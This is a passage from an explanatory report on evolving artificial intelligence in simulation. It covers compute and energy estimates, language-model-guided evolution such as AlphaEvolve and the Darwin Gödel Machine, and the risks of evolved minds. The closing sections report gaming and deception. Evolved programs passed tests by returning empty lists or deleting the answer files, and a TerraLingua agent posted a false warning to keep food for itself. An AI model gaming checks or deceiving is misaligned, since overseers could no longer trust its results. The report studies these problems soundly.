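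The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not close the gap. At the rate they assume, tenfold every 6.7 years, a century would take the 10¹⁶ FLOPS supercomputer in their comparison to about 10³¹. That would almost reach their published minimum, but it is only about a thousandth of the corrected figure, 10³⁴.

### Counting worms

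Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies when AI might transform the world, made a similar estimate in a long report on the subject. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation:

1. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. A typical ancestor over that time was tiny, and its nervous system did about as much as a nematode worm's, 10⁴ FLOPS.
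3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment, so together they did 10²⁵ FLOPS.
4. The total is 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOPS = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Both estimates happen to include the number 10²⁵, which counts neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate and calculations per second in Cotra's. Shulman and Bostrom's result is a speed, so it must be converted to a total before it can be compared with Cotra's. Running at 10³⁴ FLOPS for a year takes 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, only three times Cotra's figure.

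They agree this closely only because both assume that simulating a neuron takes little computing. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10⁴ FLOPS comes to about 33 per neuron. If a mind depended on the detailed chemistry of each cell, the total would be billions of times higher. Estimates for a human brain vary just as much. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOPS, while Cotra uses 10¹⁵.

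Cotra treats 10⁴¹ FLOP as a loose upper limit rather than a prediction of the computing needed. The limit assumes that engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, and the report gives it only a 10 per cent weight in its forecast.

### The cost of the world

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by brains. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation also has to calculate the surroundings. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a network. An estimate that leaves out this computation may be too low to serve as an upper limit.

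Sempere gives the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, as an example of a world that takes little computing to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply this by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and get 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a computer that simulates the atmosphere. Both are less than a hundred-billionth of Cotra's total. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ worms. If each worm's surroundings needed as much computing as one copy of Minecraft, simulating the world would take 50 million times as much computing as simulating the brains.

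The computing needed depends heavily on which animals need a detailed world. Suppose a team used half as much computing for the surroundings as for the brains, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPS. Spread over the Earth's surface, that would be about 10¹² FLOPS for each square of 10 by 10 metres, enough for the physics and graphics of a decent video game. It would raise Cotra's total by half, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties. Divided among the worms, though, it would be only 5,000 FLOPS each, enough for only a very simple world.

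Cotra had anticipated the objection, noting that programs that play video games currently use about as much computing as the games themselves, and that some abstract worlds, such as mathematics, take very little computing to run. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the world most like nature would be the best one for evolving intelligence. But a simple game is good evidence only about the abilities it tests. Our ancestors' choices could have consequences years later, and a world without such delayed consequences may not select for long-term planning.

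At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating life atom by atom. As Ahuja and Schmidt report it, the estimate multiplies 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, by a million to include other life and the environment, and by 10¹⁶ seconds. At one calculation per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Molecular simulations usually advance by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so that method would need far more than 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

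### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil, a researcher on AI forecasting, started with energy instead of counting animals. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At about 300 kelvins, roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The supply of energy therefore limits how much ordinary computing nature can have done.

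With the temperature already set to 300 kelvins, the estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt describe runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs in a year | 4 × 10²⁴ joules |
| Bits that this energy could erase | about 10⁴⁵ |
| Divide by 100 to 1,000 bits erased per FLOP | 10⁴² to 10⁴³ FLOP |
| Divide by 10⁴ to 10⁵, because real systems are less efficient | 10³⁷ to 10³⁹ FLOP |
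| Divide by 100 to 1,000, because most sunlight plays no part in evolution | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP |
| Multiply by a billion years | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP |

Erdil settles on 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's total.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on this by assuming that the Earth turns energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain does. They report an upper limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ counting the energy used by the rest of the body. These figures look much too low. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, the 4 × 10³³ joules in a billion years of sunlight would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, over three million times their higher figure. If life uses only a hundredth to a thousandth of that energy, the answer is between 2 × 10⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, close to Erdil's. So the sunlight method does not support a limit below Cotra's.

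How much energy a simulation would need is also uncertain, because imitating a process can take more energy than the process itself. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimates that simulating a robot with a nematode-sized nervous system uses about 9 joules an hour. A real animal weighing a milligram uses about 0.004 joules an hour.

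### How far away is the hardware?

The largest AI data centre by computing power in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It can do 2.2 × 10²¹ calculations per second at the low precision often used in AI training, according to *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is that of the language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations (FLOP).

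The table compares the estimates with both, assuming that Colossus 2 did nothing else and always ran at full speed.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Years on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, published minimum | 3 × 10³⁸ | 600 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected minimum | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 600 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
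| Erdil | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, maximum | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²² |
| Atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |

Colossus 2 would need about a hundred times the age of the universe to perform Cotra's total computation. All the world's AI chips together would still need about 100 billion years, based on The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), which reported in January that their combined computing power equaled that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

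However, Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would take 24 years, or about 40 more doublings, for a site to be able to do 10⁴¹ FLOP in a year.

But building more of the same machines would take too much energy. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a one-year run would draw about 10,000 times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Even a computer operating at Landauer's limit, erasing 100 bits per FLOP at room temperature, would use energy more than 50 times as fast as humanity did in 2010. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get below that limit, but nobody has built a large reversible computer.

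Ahuja and Schmidt mention a reason to doubt that engineers need anything close to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra estimates that our ancestors did 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so training GPT-4 in the early 2020s used about as much computation as two seconds of evolution. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly two minutes of evolution. Those models are far more capable than anything two minutes of worm evolution would produce, though they had the advantage of learning from human writing.

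### The energy bill

Winfield estimated the cost in energy directly:

E = g × p × e

Here g is the number of generations, p is the population and e is the energy for simulating and testing one creature. For a creature with a human-sized brain, Winfield puts e at 10¹⁴ kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules. He then multiplies by a million to cover the generations, the population, other species that evolve alongside, and failed runs, which gives 100,000 exajoules. People used about 539 exajoules in 2010. At that rate, evolving a human-level AI would take all of humanity's energy for nearly 200 years.

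Winfield's estimate of the energy per creature now looks too high. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS, hardware as efficient as Colossus 2 could run one on about 430 watts. Thirty years of life would then take 4 × 10¹¹ joules, about 250,000 times less than he assumed, and the total would fall to about seven hours of humanity's energy use.

The factor of a million, however, is very small, and Winfield acknowledges that it is very optimistic. It covers only a thousand generations of a thousand creatures, with no allowance for other species or for failures. On the same hardware, Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP would take as much energy as humans use in 80 million years. The difference between seven hours and 80 million years comes almost entirely from how many creatures must be simulated before one of them is intelligent.

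### What could an engineer leave out?

Natural selection was not trying to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which a programmer could waste less effort:

- Select for problem-solving directly, with tests that get harder in small steps. Much of natural selection acts on other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Stop producing mutations that have always been lethal.
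- Use what earlier mutations did to predict the effects of similar ones.
- Notice when a population is stuck on a mediocre design, and make it explore more widely.
- Test a creature with a few short tasks instead of simulating its whole life.

Skipping the evolution of cell chemistry and using an abstract environment would also save computing, but neither lowers these estimates further. The estimates cover only neurons, so they already leave out cell chemistry and the environment.

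Starting the simulation later in evolutionary history would save more computing. Suppose a team already had software as intelligent as the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and evolved it for a simulated six million years in a population of 10,000. At 10¹⁵ FLOPS per brain, this would take about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, 50 million times less than Cotra's total. Colossus 2 could do it in about 27,000 years, though building the ancestor's mind might be most of the problem.

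Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the total savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applied to Cotra's figure, these would reduce the run on Colossus 2 to 14 million years, 140 years or five millionths of a second. The last is absurd as a forecast, but it illustrates how little we can infer from the historical total about how much computing a well-designed search would need.

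Nobody can narrow this range much, because there is no successful run to measure. The savings also can't simply be multiplied together. A smaller population takes less computing, but it contains fewer useful mutations and loses more of them by chance. Short tests also save computing, but they may select for the wrong thing, as selection for neural complexity did in Polyworld. If such a shortcut removes whatever made intelligence useful, the run will never produce a mind.

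### How much can a genome learn in one generation?

Each generation provides only a limited amount of selection, so computing power is not the only limit. The physicist David MacKay studied this limit in a simple model, which Shulman and Bostrom cite as one way to estimate the power of evolution. In the model, a genome's fitness is the number of ones among its G bits, as in the six-bit strings at the start of this report. The population doubles in each generation, and the fitter half survives.

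A population gains at most about one correct bit per generation without sex, but with sex it can gain a number of bits proportional to √G, where G is the genome's size in bits. If half the bits in a 100-million-bit genome are correct at the start, correcting the rest would take about 50 million generations without sex and some tens of thousands with it.

A smaller genome of 10,000 bits shows where the gain comes from. Two unrelated parents with half their bits correct differ at about 5,000 positions. A child takes each of these bits from one parent or the other at random, so the number of correct bits per child has a standard deviation of about 35. The better half of the children are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only that half raises the average by 0.8 × 35 = 28 correct bits. Clones differ only by mutation, and once most bits are correct, most mutations do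 harm. Clones also cannot combine good mutations from different lines, so one line has to replace the other.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reaches a stricter limit by counting survivors. If two of 16 children survive, selection has halved the group three times, which provides three bits of information. The essay concludes that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, even with sex. But this counts selection across the whole population as a single choice. Selection acts in many families at once, and sex lets later generations combine the results, which is why MacKay's population can exceed the limit.

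Programmers can get the same benefit from crossover. Andrews and Salzberg extend MacKay's models in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* to compare genetic algorithms with methods that improve a solution by random changes alone. The benefit depends on MacKay's assumption that each correct bit helps by itself. When genes work only in particular combinations, as many of the genes for a brain probably do, crossover can also break up the combinations that selection has favored.

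These limits make it impractical to evolve a large brain connection by connection. Winfield puts the number of connections in a human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. At one bit per generation, a genome that stored a single bit for each connection would need around 10¹⁴ generations to evolve. In MacKay's model, sexual reproduction reduces this to the order of 10 million. The human genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, too few to specify each connection, and instead contains a recipe for growing a brain that then learns. A virtual genome could do the same, but each creature would then have to spend time learning before selection could act on the quality of its recipe.

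### Why more processors are not enough

A team with a million processors can test a million creatures at once, but it still has to run the generations one after another, because each generation's genomes depend on which creatures in the previous generation survived.

Bigger populations only slightly increase the progress made in each generation. If a trait follows a normal bell curve, the best half of a population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best 1 per cent average 2.7, and the best one in a million about 5. By the breeder's equation, breeding from the best one in a million therefore produces only about six times as much change per generation as breeding from the best half. Ahuja and Schmidt quote the AI researcher John Schulman making a similar point about whole runs, that doing N computations side by side and picking one is "way less useful" than doing one computation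 N times as long.

Long childhoods would slow simulated evolution a great deal. Suppose creatures need 20 years to grow up and learn, and the simulation runs a thousand times faster than real time. Each generation would take about a week, and a million generations would take 20,000 years. The six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees contain about 240,000 generations of 25 years. To simulate that many in a decade, each 20-year childhood would have to take 22 minutes, which is nearly 500,000 times faster than real time.

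Splitting each brain among more processors helps only until they spend most of their time waiting for one another. To run about 500,000 times faster than real time, a simulation has to compute each millisecond of brain activity in about two billionths of a second. Light travels 60 centimetres in that time, so processors simulating parts of a brain that interact every millisecond could not be much further apart than that. Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical run, which fits a billion years of evolution into one year, would have to simulate each millisecond in a trillionth of a second. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in that time, and a typical processor takes hundreds of times longer to complete a single step. No number of processors could run that simulation in a year. The programmers would have to accept a longer run, or find creatures that need far fewer generations or much less time to learn.

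## Can language models speed up evolution in software?

Better mutations can reduce the number of generations evolution needs. In nearly all the systems described so far, mutation was blind. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models to propose the changes instead. These models have learned from huge amounts of human-written code, so the edits they suggest usually run and often make sense.

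### Informed mutations

Random changes often break ordinary program code. In an experiment from *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) followed a short program through three generations of imperfect copying. Of 60 copies, 17 contained errors, and none of those 17 could reproduce.

Random mutation does worst when several changes have to happen together. Suppose a program has 200 symbols, each of one of 50 kinds, and an improvement requires changing three particular symbols at once. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three symbols and about 118,000 (49³) ways to change them, so a random triple change has about a one in 155 billion chance of being right. At one test per second, finding it would take about 5,000 years on average. A language model that can infer the program's purpose might suggest the right change once in 20 attempts.

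Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as "evolution through large models". They started from a simple program that built a walking machine in a two-dimensional world, and a language model proposed the edits. The process produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for walkers, a kind of problem absent from the model's training data.

The larger ambition behind such work dates from 2019, when Jeff Clune, one of the inventors of POET, proposed "AI-generating algorithms". Clune thought that most AI researchers were trying to discover the components of intelligence one by one, hoping that somebody would later fit them together. He suggested instead building an algorithm that would produce general AI by itself. It would have to search for neural network architectures and learning rules, and generate the environments in which the networks learn.

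Clune cited evolution on Earth as a precedent, since a simple process had produced brains capable of learning. But his proposal did not require repeating that process, because the networks could learn by gradient descent during their "lifetimes" and the outer search could use any method that worked. Language models were still poor programmers in 2019, but once they could write useful code, they became an obvious way to carry out the outer search.

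### One cycle

Many of these systems evolve coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which gives the model instructions and tools for opening files and running commands. The evolving part is the surrounding program. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, which stores earlier agents and their scores. Suppose the chosen agent solves 20 per cent of a set of programming tasks.
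2. Propose an edit. A language model reads the agent's code and the record of a failed task. It notices that the agent always opens whole files, which fill up the space it has for text, and adds a tool for viewing only selected lines.
3. Test the new agent on the programming tasks. Suppose it solves 24 per cent.
4. Store the new agent and its score in the archive. The parent stays there too, so a later cycle can return to it and try something else.

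Steps 1, 3 and 4 resemble those of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Step 2 replaces a random change with one made for a reason, though the reason may be wrong.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves programs for problems whose answers a computer can score. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the scoring function. Two versions of the company's Gemini model then propose edits, a fast one to generate many ideas and a more capable one to generate better ideas. The models' input also includes earlier programs from the archive, with their scores.

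The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The usual method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49, the record in this setting for 56 years. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. At Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average, and it sped up a calculation enough to shorten Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

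AlphaEvolve's developers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them and rerunning it on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when the models always edited the original program instead of building on evolved ones, and when only a smaller model proposed the edits. AlphaEvolve's performance therefore depended on both selection and good mutations.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

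Later that month, Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, which applies the cycle to the agent that does the editing. Its name refers to a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring a proof (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*).

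The first agent could do little more than run commands and edit files. Each agent chosen as a parent edited its own code to produce an offspring, which entered the archive if it still worked and could edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring were more likely to be chosen. The language model stayed the same throughout.

The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, in which a repair has to pass the project's own tests. The researchers also ran two reduced versions:

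| Version | Share of SWE-bench tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The original agent | 20% |
| Best agent from the full system, after 80 rounds | 50% |
| The original agent writes all the edits | about 39% |
| No archive, so each edit starts from the latest agent | about 23% |

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, made several attempts at a problem and chose among them, and kept a record of what they had already tried.

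Removing the archive eliminated nearly all of the gain. The archive lets the system keep low-scoring agents whose descendants may score well, and the best agent's ancestors included some that scored lower than their own parents. The lineage that evolved EQU in Avida also included a harmful mutation. Letting improved agents write the next edits added about 11 percentage points, which suggests that becoming better at programming helped them improve their own code.

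Eighty rounds is very few for evolution by random mutation. A typical run of Karl Sims's walkers and swimmers tested 15,000 to 30,000 creatures. But producing and testing the new agents over 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per round.

### The successors of 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the overall procedure for choosing and requesting edits. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor from a group that again included Zhang and Clune, also lets agents change the procedure for making edits. Yu and colleagues report that this improved performance on several kinds of task.

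In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents use discoveries from other branches of the family tree, which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do. The method chooses parents in pairs. The two parents see each other's past edits, a task each has failed and the logs of those failures, and each produces one offspring.

They rank possible parents by

score = performance × √novelty

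Novelty is an agent's average distance from the four agents most like it. To find the distance between two agents, the computer divides the number of tasks both solve by the square root of the product of their individual totals, and subtracts the result from 1. If each solves ten tasks and eight are the same, the distance is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves multiplied by the square root of its novelty. An agent that solves 60 per cent of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. One that solves only 40 per cent but has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it ranks higher.

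Weng and colleagues compared their system with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran that version for twice as many rounds so that both systems produced the same number of agents.

| Test | Group-evolving agents | Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun | Leading human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% | 52.0% |

Sharing experience seems to have helped. But evolution alone does not explain the rise from the starting score of 20 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. To save money, Weng and colleagues used a cheaper language model for the first two-thirds of that run and a stronger one for the rest. The rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine switched at the same stage, so comparing the two runs is fair. The human-designed agents used a different model again, so the last column is weaker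 evidence of how evolution compares with human design.

Yu and colleagues evolved optimisation programs, which search for the best settings for a problem. One agent edited the programs, and a second edited both agents' instructions. In 100 rounds, the agents turned a simple template into programs that outperformed the best human-designed ones in three areas of optimisation.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that help to improve themselves. It concludes that they can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones, but that existing studies do not show improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates.

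### Evolution, breeding or engineering?

The coding agents meet Lewontin's three conditions, so the process is virtual evolution. A written score guides the choice of parents, as in breeding, but the language model designs the mutations.

The process also resembles ordinary programming. A programmer edits an existing version of some software, runs the tests and saves the result. Versions compete for users, and new versions inherit most of the old code. Lewontin's conditions therefore do not distinguish evolution from engineering.

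How much of an improvement comes from selection depends on how good the language model's proposals are. If its first proposal were always the best possible one, the archive of earlier versions would add nothing, and the process would be ordinary engineering. All of the improvement would come from selection if the proposals were random. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between these extremes. Its edits were good enough that 80 rounds raised the score by 30 points, but without the archive the gain was only about three points.

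Weng and colleagues see no reason to stay close to biology, since software agents can share what they have learned without being related. Departing from biology is sensible if the aim is better software, but it makes these systems poor evidence for the argument from human evolution. In AlphaEvolve, much of the ingenuity was already in Gemini before the first generation.

### Can the results surpass the model?

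Language models can speed up evolution on a particular problem. Suppose a solution requires 20 improvements, and a language model has a one in 20 chance of finding each one per attempt. Its chance of writing the whole solution at once is one in 20²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. If a test can detect each improvement and an archive stores it, the whole solution takes about 400 attempts on average. AlphaEvolve's matrix method seems to be a real example, because Gemini could not have copied a method that nobody had published.

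The calculation assumes that every step raises the score and that the model has some chance of proposing it. If the model proposed one of the 20 improvements only once in a trillion attempts, the archive would not help much. A random mutation might then be just as likely to produce that improvement, which is a reason to keep using some random mutations.

It is harder for such a system to become generally more intelligent than its model. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed how its agents used a language model, but not the model itself. Better tools and working methods can help a great deal, as they do for people, but they do not remove every limit on what the model can understand.

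To raise those limits, someone has to use the results to build a better model, which has already happened on a small scale. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of later Gemini models, and Lehman and colleagues used their evolved walkers as training data for another language model. If such gains accumulated, evolution in software could contribute to a mind much more capable than the one that proposed the first edits, though that mind would still be built mostly by gradient descent.

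### Who writes the tests?

People wrote the tests for all of these systems. SWE-bench relies on tests that programmers wrote for their own projects, and AlphaEvolve's users have to supply a scoring function. Yu and colleagues score a minimisation run by

(starting value − final value) ÷ (starting value − best possible value)

If a run starts at 100 and reaches 40, and the best possible value is 20, the score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Calculating this score requires knowing the best possible value, so the program evolved on problems that people had already solved, though it can then work on problems whose answers nobody knows.

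A good test can check work that people could not do themselves. For example, a computer can check a proof that no mathematician could find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent AI results in mathematics that come with such proofs. Automatic checking makes mathematics and programming well suited to evolution in software, but there is no comparable test for good judgement or for intelligence in general. Wen names the quality of feedback and independent checking as two of the main constraints on self-improving systems.

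### A world without a test

One response is to leave the test out, as Tierra did. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world of this kind, in which 20 language-model agents start on a 50 × 50 grid with food. They can move, talk, give or take energy, reproduce, and write notes that others can read, change or destroy. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 steps. Offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits, such as openness and dominance. Selection is implicit because no goal or score determines which agents reproduce.

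All the agents use the same language model, and its weights never change, but their notes can accumulate because they remain after the agents that wrote them are gone. After each run, another language model rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes and identified which notes built on which others.

The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps, which is at least 30 lifetimes. Four of the versions gave these averages:

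| Version | Steps the population survived | Notes per agent | Share of notes rated above 4.2 for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% |
| The same, but agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% |
| Scarce food, but nobody could read the notes | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% |

Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out. In the first version, most notes scored zero for novelty and only about one in 500 scored highly. But agents kept building on earlier notes, and the longest chains of descent averaged 175 notes. With plentiful food, the share of highly novel notes was five times as large, but the longest chains averaged only 102, and the notes were less complex. *TerraLingua* concludes that open-endedness requires new things not only to appear but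 also to last and serve as a basis for others.

A few notes offering to share energy grew into a formal protocol and then a master plan. In one run, notes ordering everyone to report to a command post prompted manifestos for freedom, followed by new threats. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to have the area to itself.

The novelty ratings may overstate how inventive the populations were. A note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because nothing like it existed yet in that world. Another scored 4 for announcing a hub that could transfer energy, although notes in TerraLingua can only carry text. Wikis, protocols and manifestos also appear in the human writing used to train the language model, so the populations may have been rediscovering human institutions more than inventing their own.

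Thirty lifetimes also don't show that novelty would last, because many earlier worlds were lively at first and then stalled. TerraLingua suggests that shared writing gives a population something to build on, which most of those worlds lacked. But its agents could not evolve better brains. Mutation changed their personalities, and any growth in knowledge had to happen in the notes.

### When the language model is the organism

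In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model produces the mutations and the agents' code evolves. Hintze asked whether a language model could itself reproduce and evolve.

A language model that copies its own file replicates but, like most computer viruses, does not evolve, because every copy is exact. Imperfect copies can evolve. In Hintze's experiments, mainly with tiny language models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, offspring inherited mutations, and traits under selection improved while the rest drifted. In another version of the experiment, lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled. Hintze also tried a larger pre-trained model, still small by current standards. Its offspring acquired only part of its knowledge, and the process took days of computing. Hintze considers this form of reproduction technically and economically infeasible for large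 models at present.

Selection can also end evolution by removing its supply of mutations. In the short program's three generations, about 14 of every 20 copies were exact, and the others could not reproduce. A rival that always copied itself exactly would produce 20 viable offspring for every 14 from the short program. If the two lineages started equally common, the rival's would be about 35 times as common as the short program's after ten generations.

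Selection also favors lower mutation rates in living things, but chance and the time and energy that accurate copying takes keep those rates above zero. A language model can copy itself perfectly, so selection can drive its mutation rate to zero. The lineage then couldn't adapt if conditions changed. A programmer could prevent this by forcing errors into every copy, as Avida does, but without such intervention a population might lose the ability to evolve.

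### The place of evolution in current AI

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 came mainly from gradient-based training on human data and feedback. Evolutionary methods have made minor contributions by improving the code around language models and some of the software used to train them.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of AI algorithms threefold. Together these increase effective computing 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, it rises by 1 per cent about every three days, so AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time was worth about three days of ordinary progress. A steady supply of such savings would matter more, and Genewein and colleagues say that efficiency gains come largely from many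 small changes.

Google DeepMind's November 2026 essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) names four routes by which AI might go from human level to superintelligence: scaling models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Simulated evolution is not among them. The longer report, *From AGI to ASI*, sets out the same routes and mentions AlphaEvolve in passing, among examples of what AI can already do at high cost.

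Evolutionary methods can still play a part in these routes. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), for example, lists the Darwin Gödel Machine under recursive self-improvement. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credits recursive self-improvement for much of the lab's recent progress (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*). But AI can help build its successors without any population or selection, for instance by writing code or preparing training data.

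Biological evolution is also an analogy for coordination among agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) point out that major transitions in the history of life, such as the origin of multicellular organisms, were highly social. They suggest that human-level AI may likewise arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. These agents could come from ordinary training, without first evolving in a virtual world.

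## What risks come with evolving minds?

A team that evolved a mind would have designed its environment, but not the mind itself. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) calls this "second order engineering", because people build an evolutionary system and the system then builds the product. The team would know the mutation rate, the rules for reproduction and perhaps the fitness score, but might have little idea what the mind wanted or how it worked.

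### Motives that nobody wrote down

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what the experimenters hope for (the ideal objective), what the process selects for (the explicit incentives) and what the evolved creatures pursue (the agent incentives). The last two differed in human evolution. Selection favoured people who left offspring, but people evolved hunger, sexual desire and other drives that led them to have children, rather than a general wish to have as many as possible. With birth control, people can now satisfy sexual desire without having children.

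Suppose berries are the only food in a virtual world and also the only red objects. One creature evolves a drive to eat, and another evolves a drive to collect red things. They gather the same berries and leave the same number of offspring, so selection favours neither drive. The programmers cannot tell the two creatures apart by their behaviour until somebody adds a red object that isn't food. A mind that evolved over a million generations could have many such drives, and some might become apparent only after it left the world it evolved in.

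Looking inside the mind may not settle the matter. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that methods for interpreting neural networks often need a lot of manual work and suit particular kinds of network. Evolution might produce new kinds, with their own ways of learning, that could be as hard to understand as a brain. The team could record every signal in a simulated brain and replay any moment of its life, which neuroscientists cannot do with a real one, but the record would not by itself explain the brain's activity.

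Bostrom objects to evolutionary search for a related reason. Writing in The Conversation, he says that the developers of the first human-level machine should know what they are doing, ideally well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more intelligent. He calls paths that rely on brute computing power, such as extensive use of genetic algorithms, undesirable because they could more easily succeed without anyone fully understanding the result. He therefore sees a drawback in one of the main attractions of simulated evolution, that nobody needs to understand intelligence first.

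This objection also applies to deep learning systems, which engineers find largely opaque too, as Boudry and Friederich note. Bostrom's point is therefore a strong reason to prefer a machine that its designers understand, but a weaker reason to prefer an ordinary neural network to an evolved one.

### Meeting the score and missing the intent

Even in simple systems, what evolves can differ greatly from what the programmer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers, including the one about Sims's tall creatures that fell over instead of walking.

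GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. When researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, the "repaired" version always returned an empty list. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the test gave every program a perfect score when there were no answers to compare its output with.

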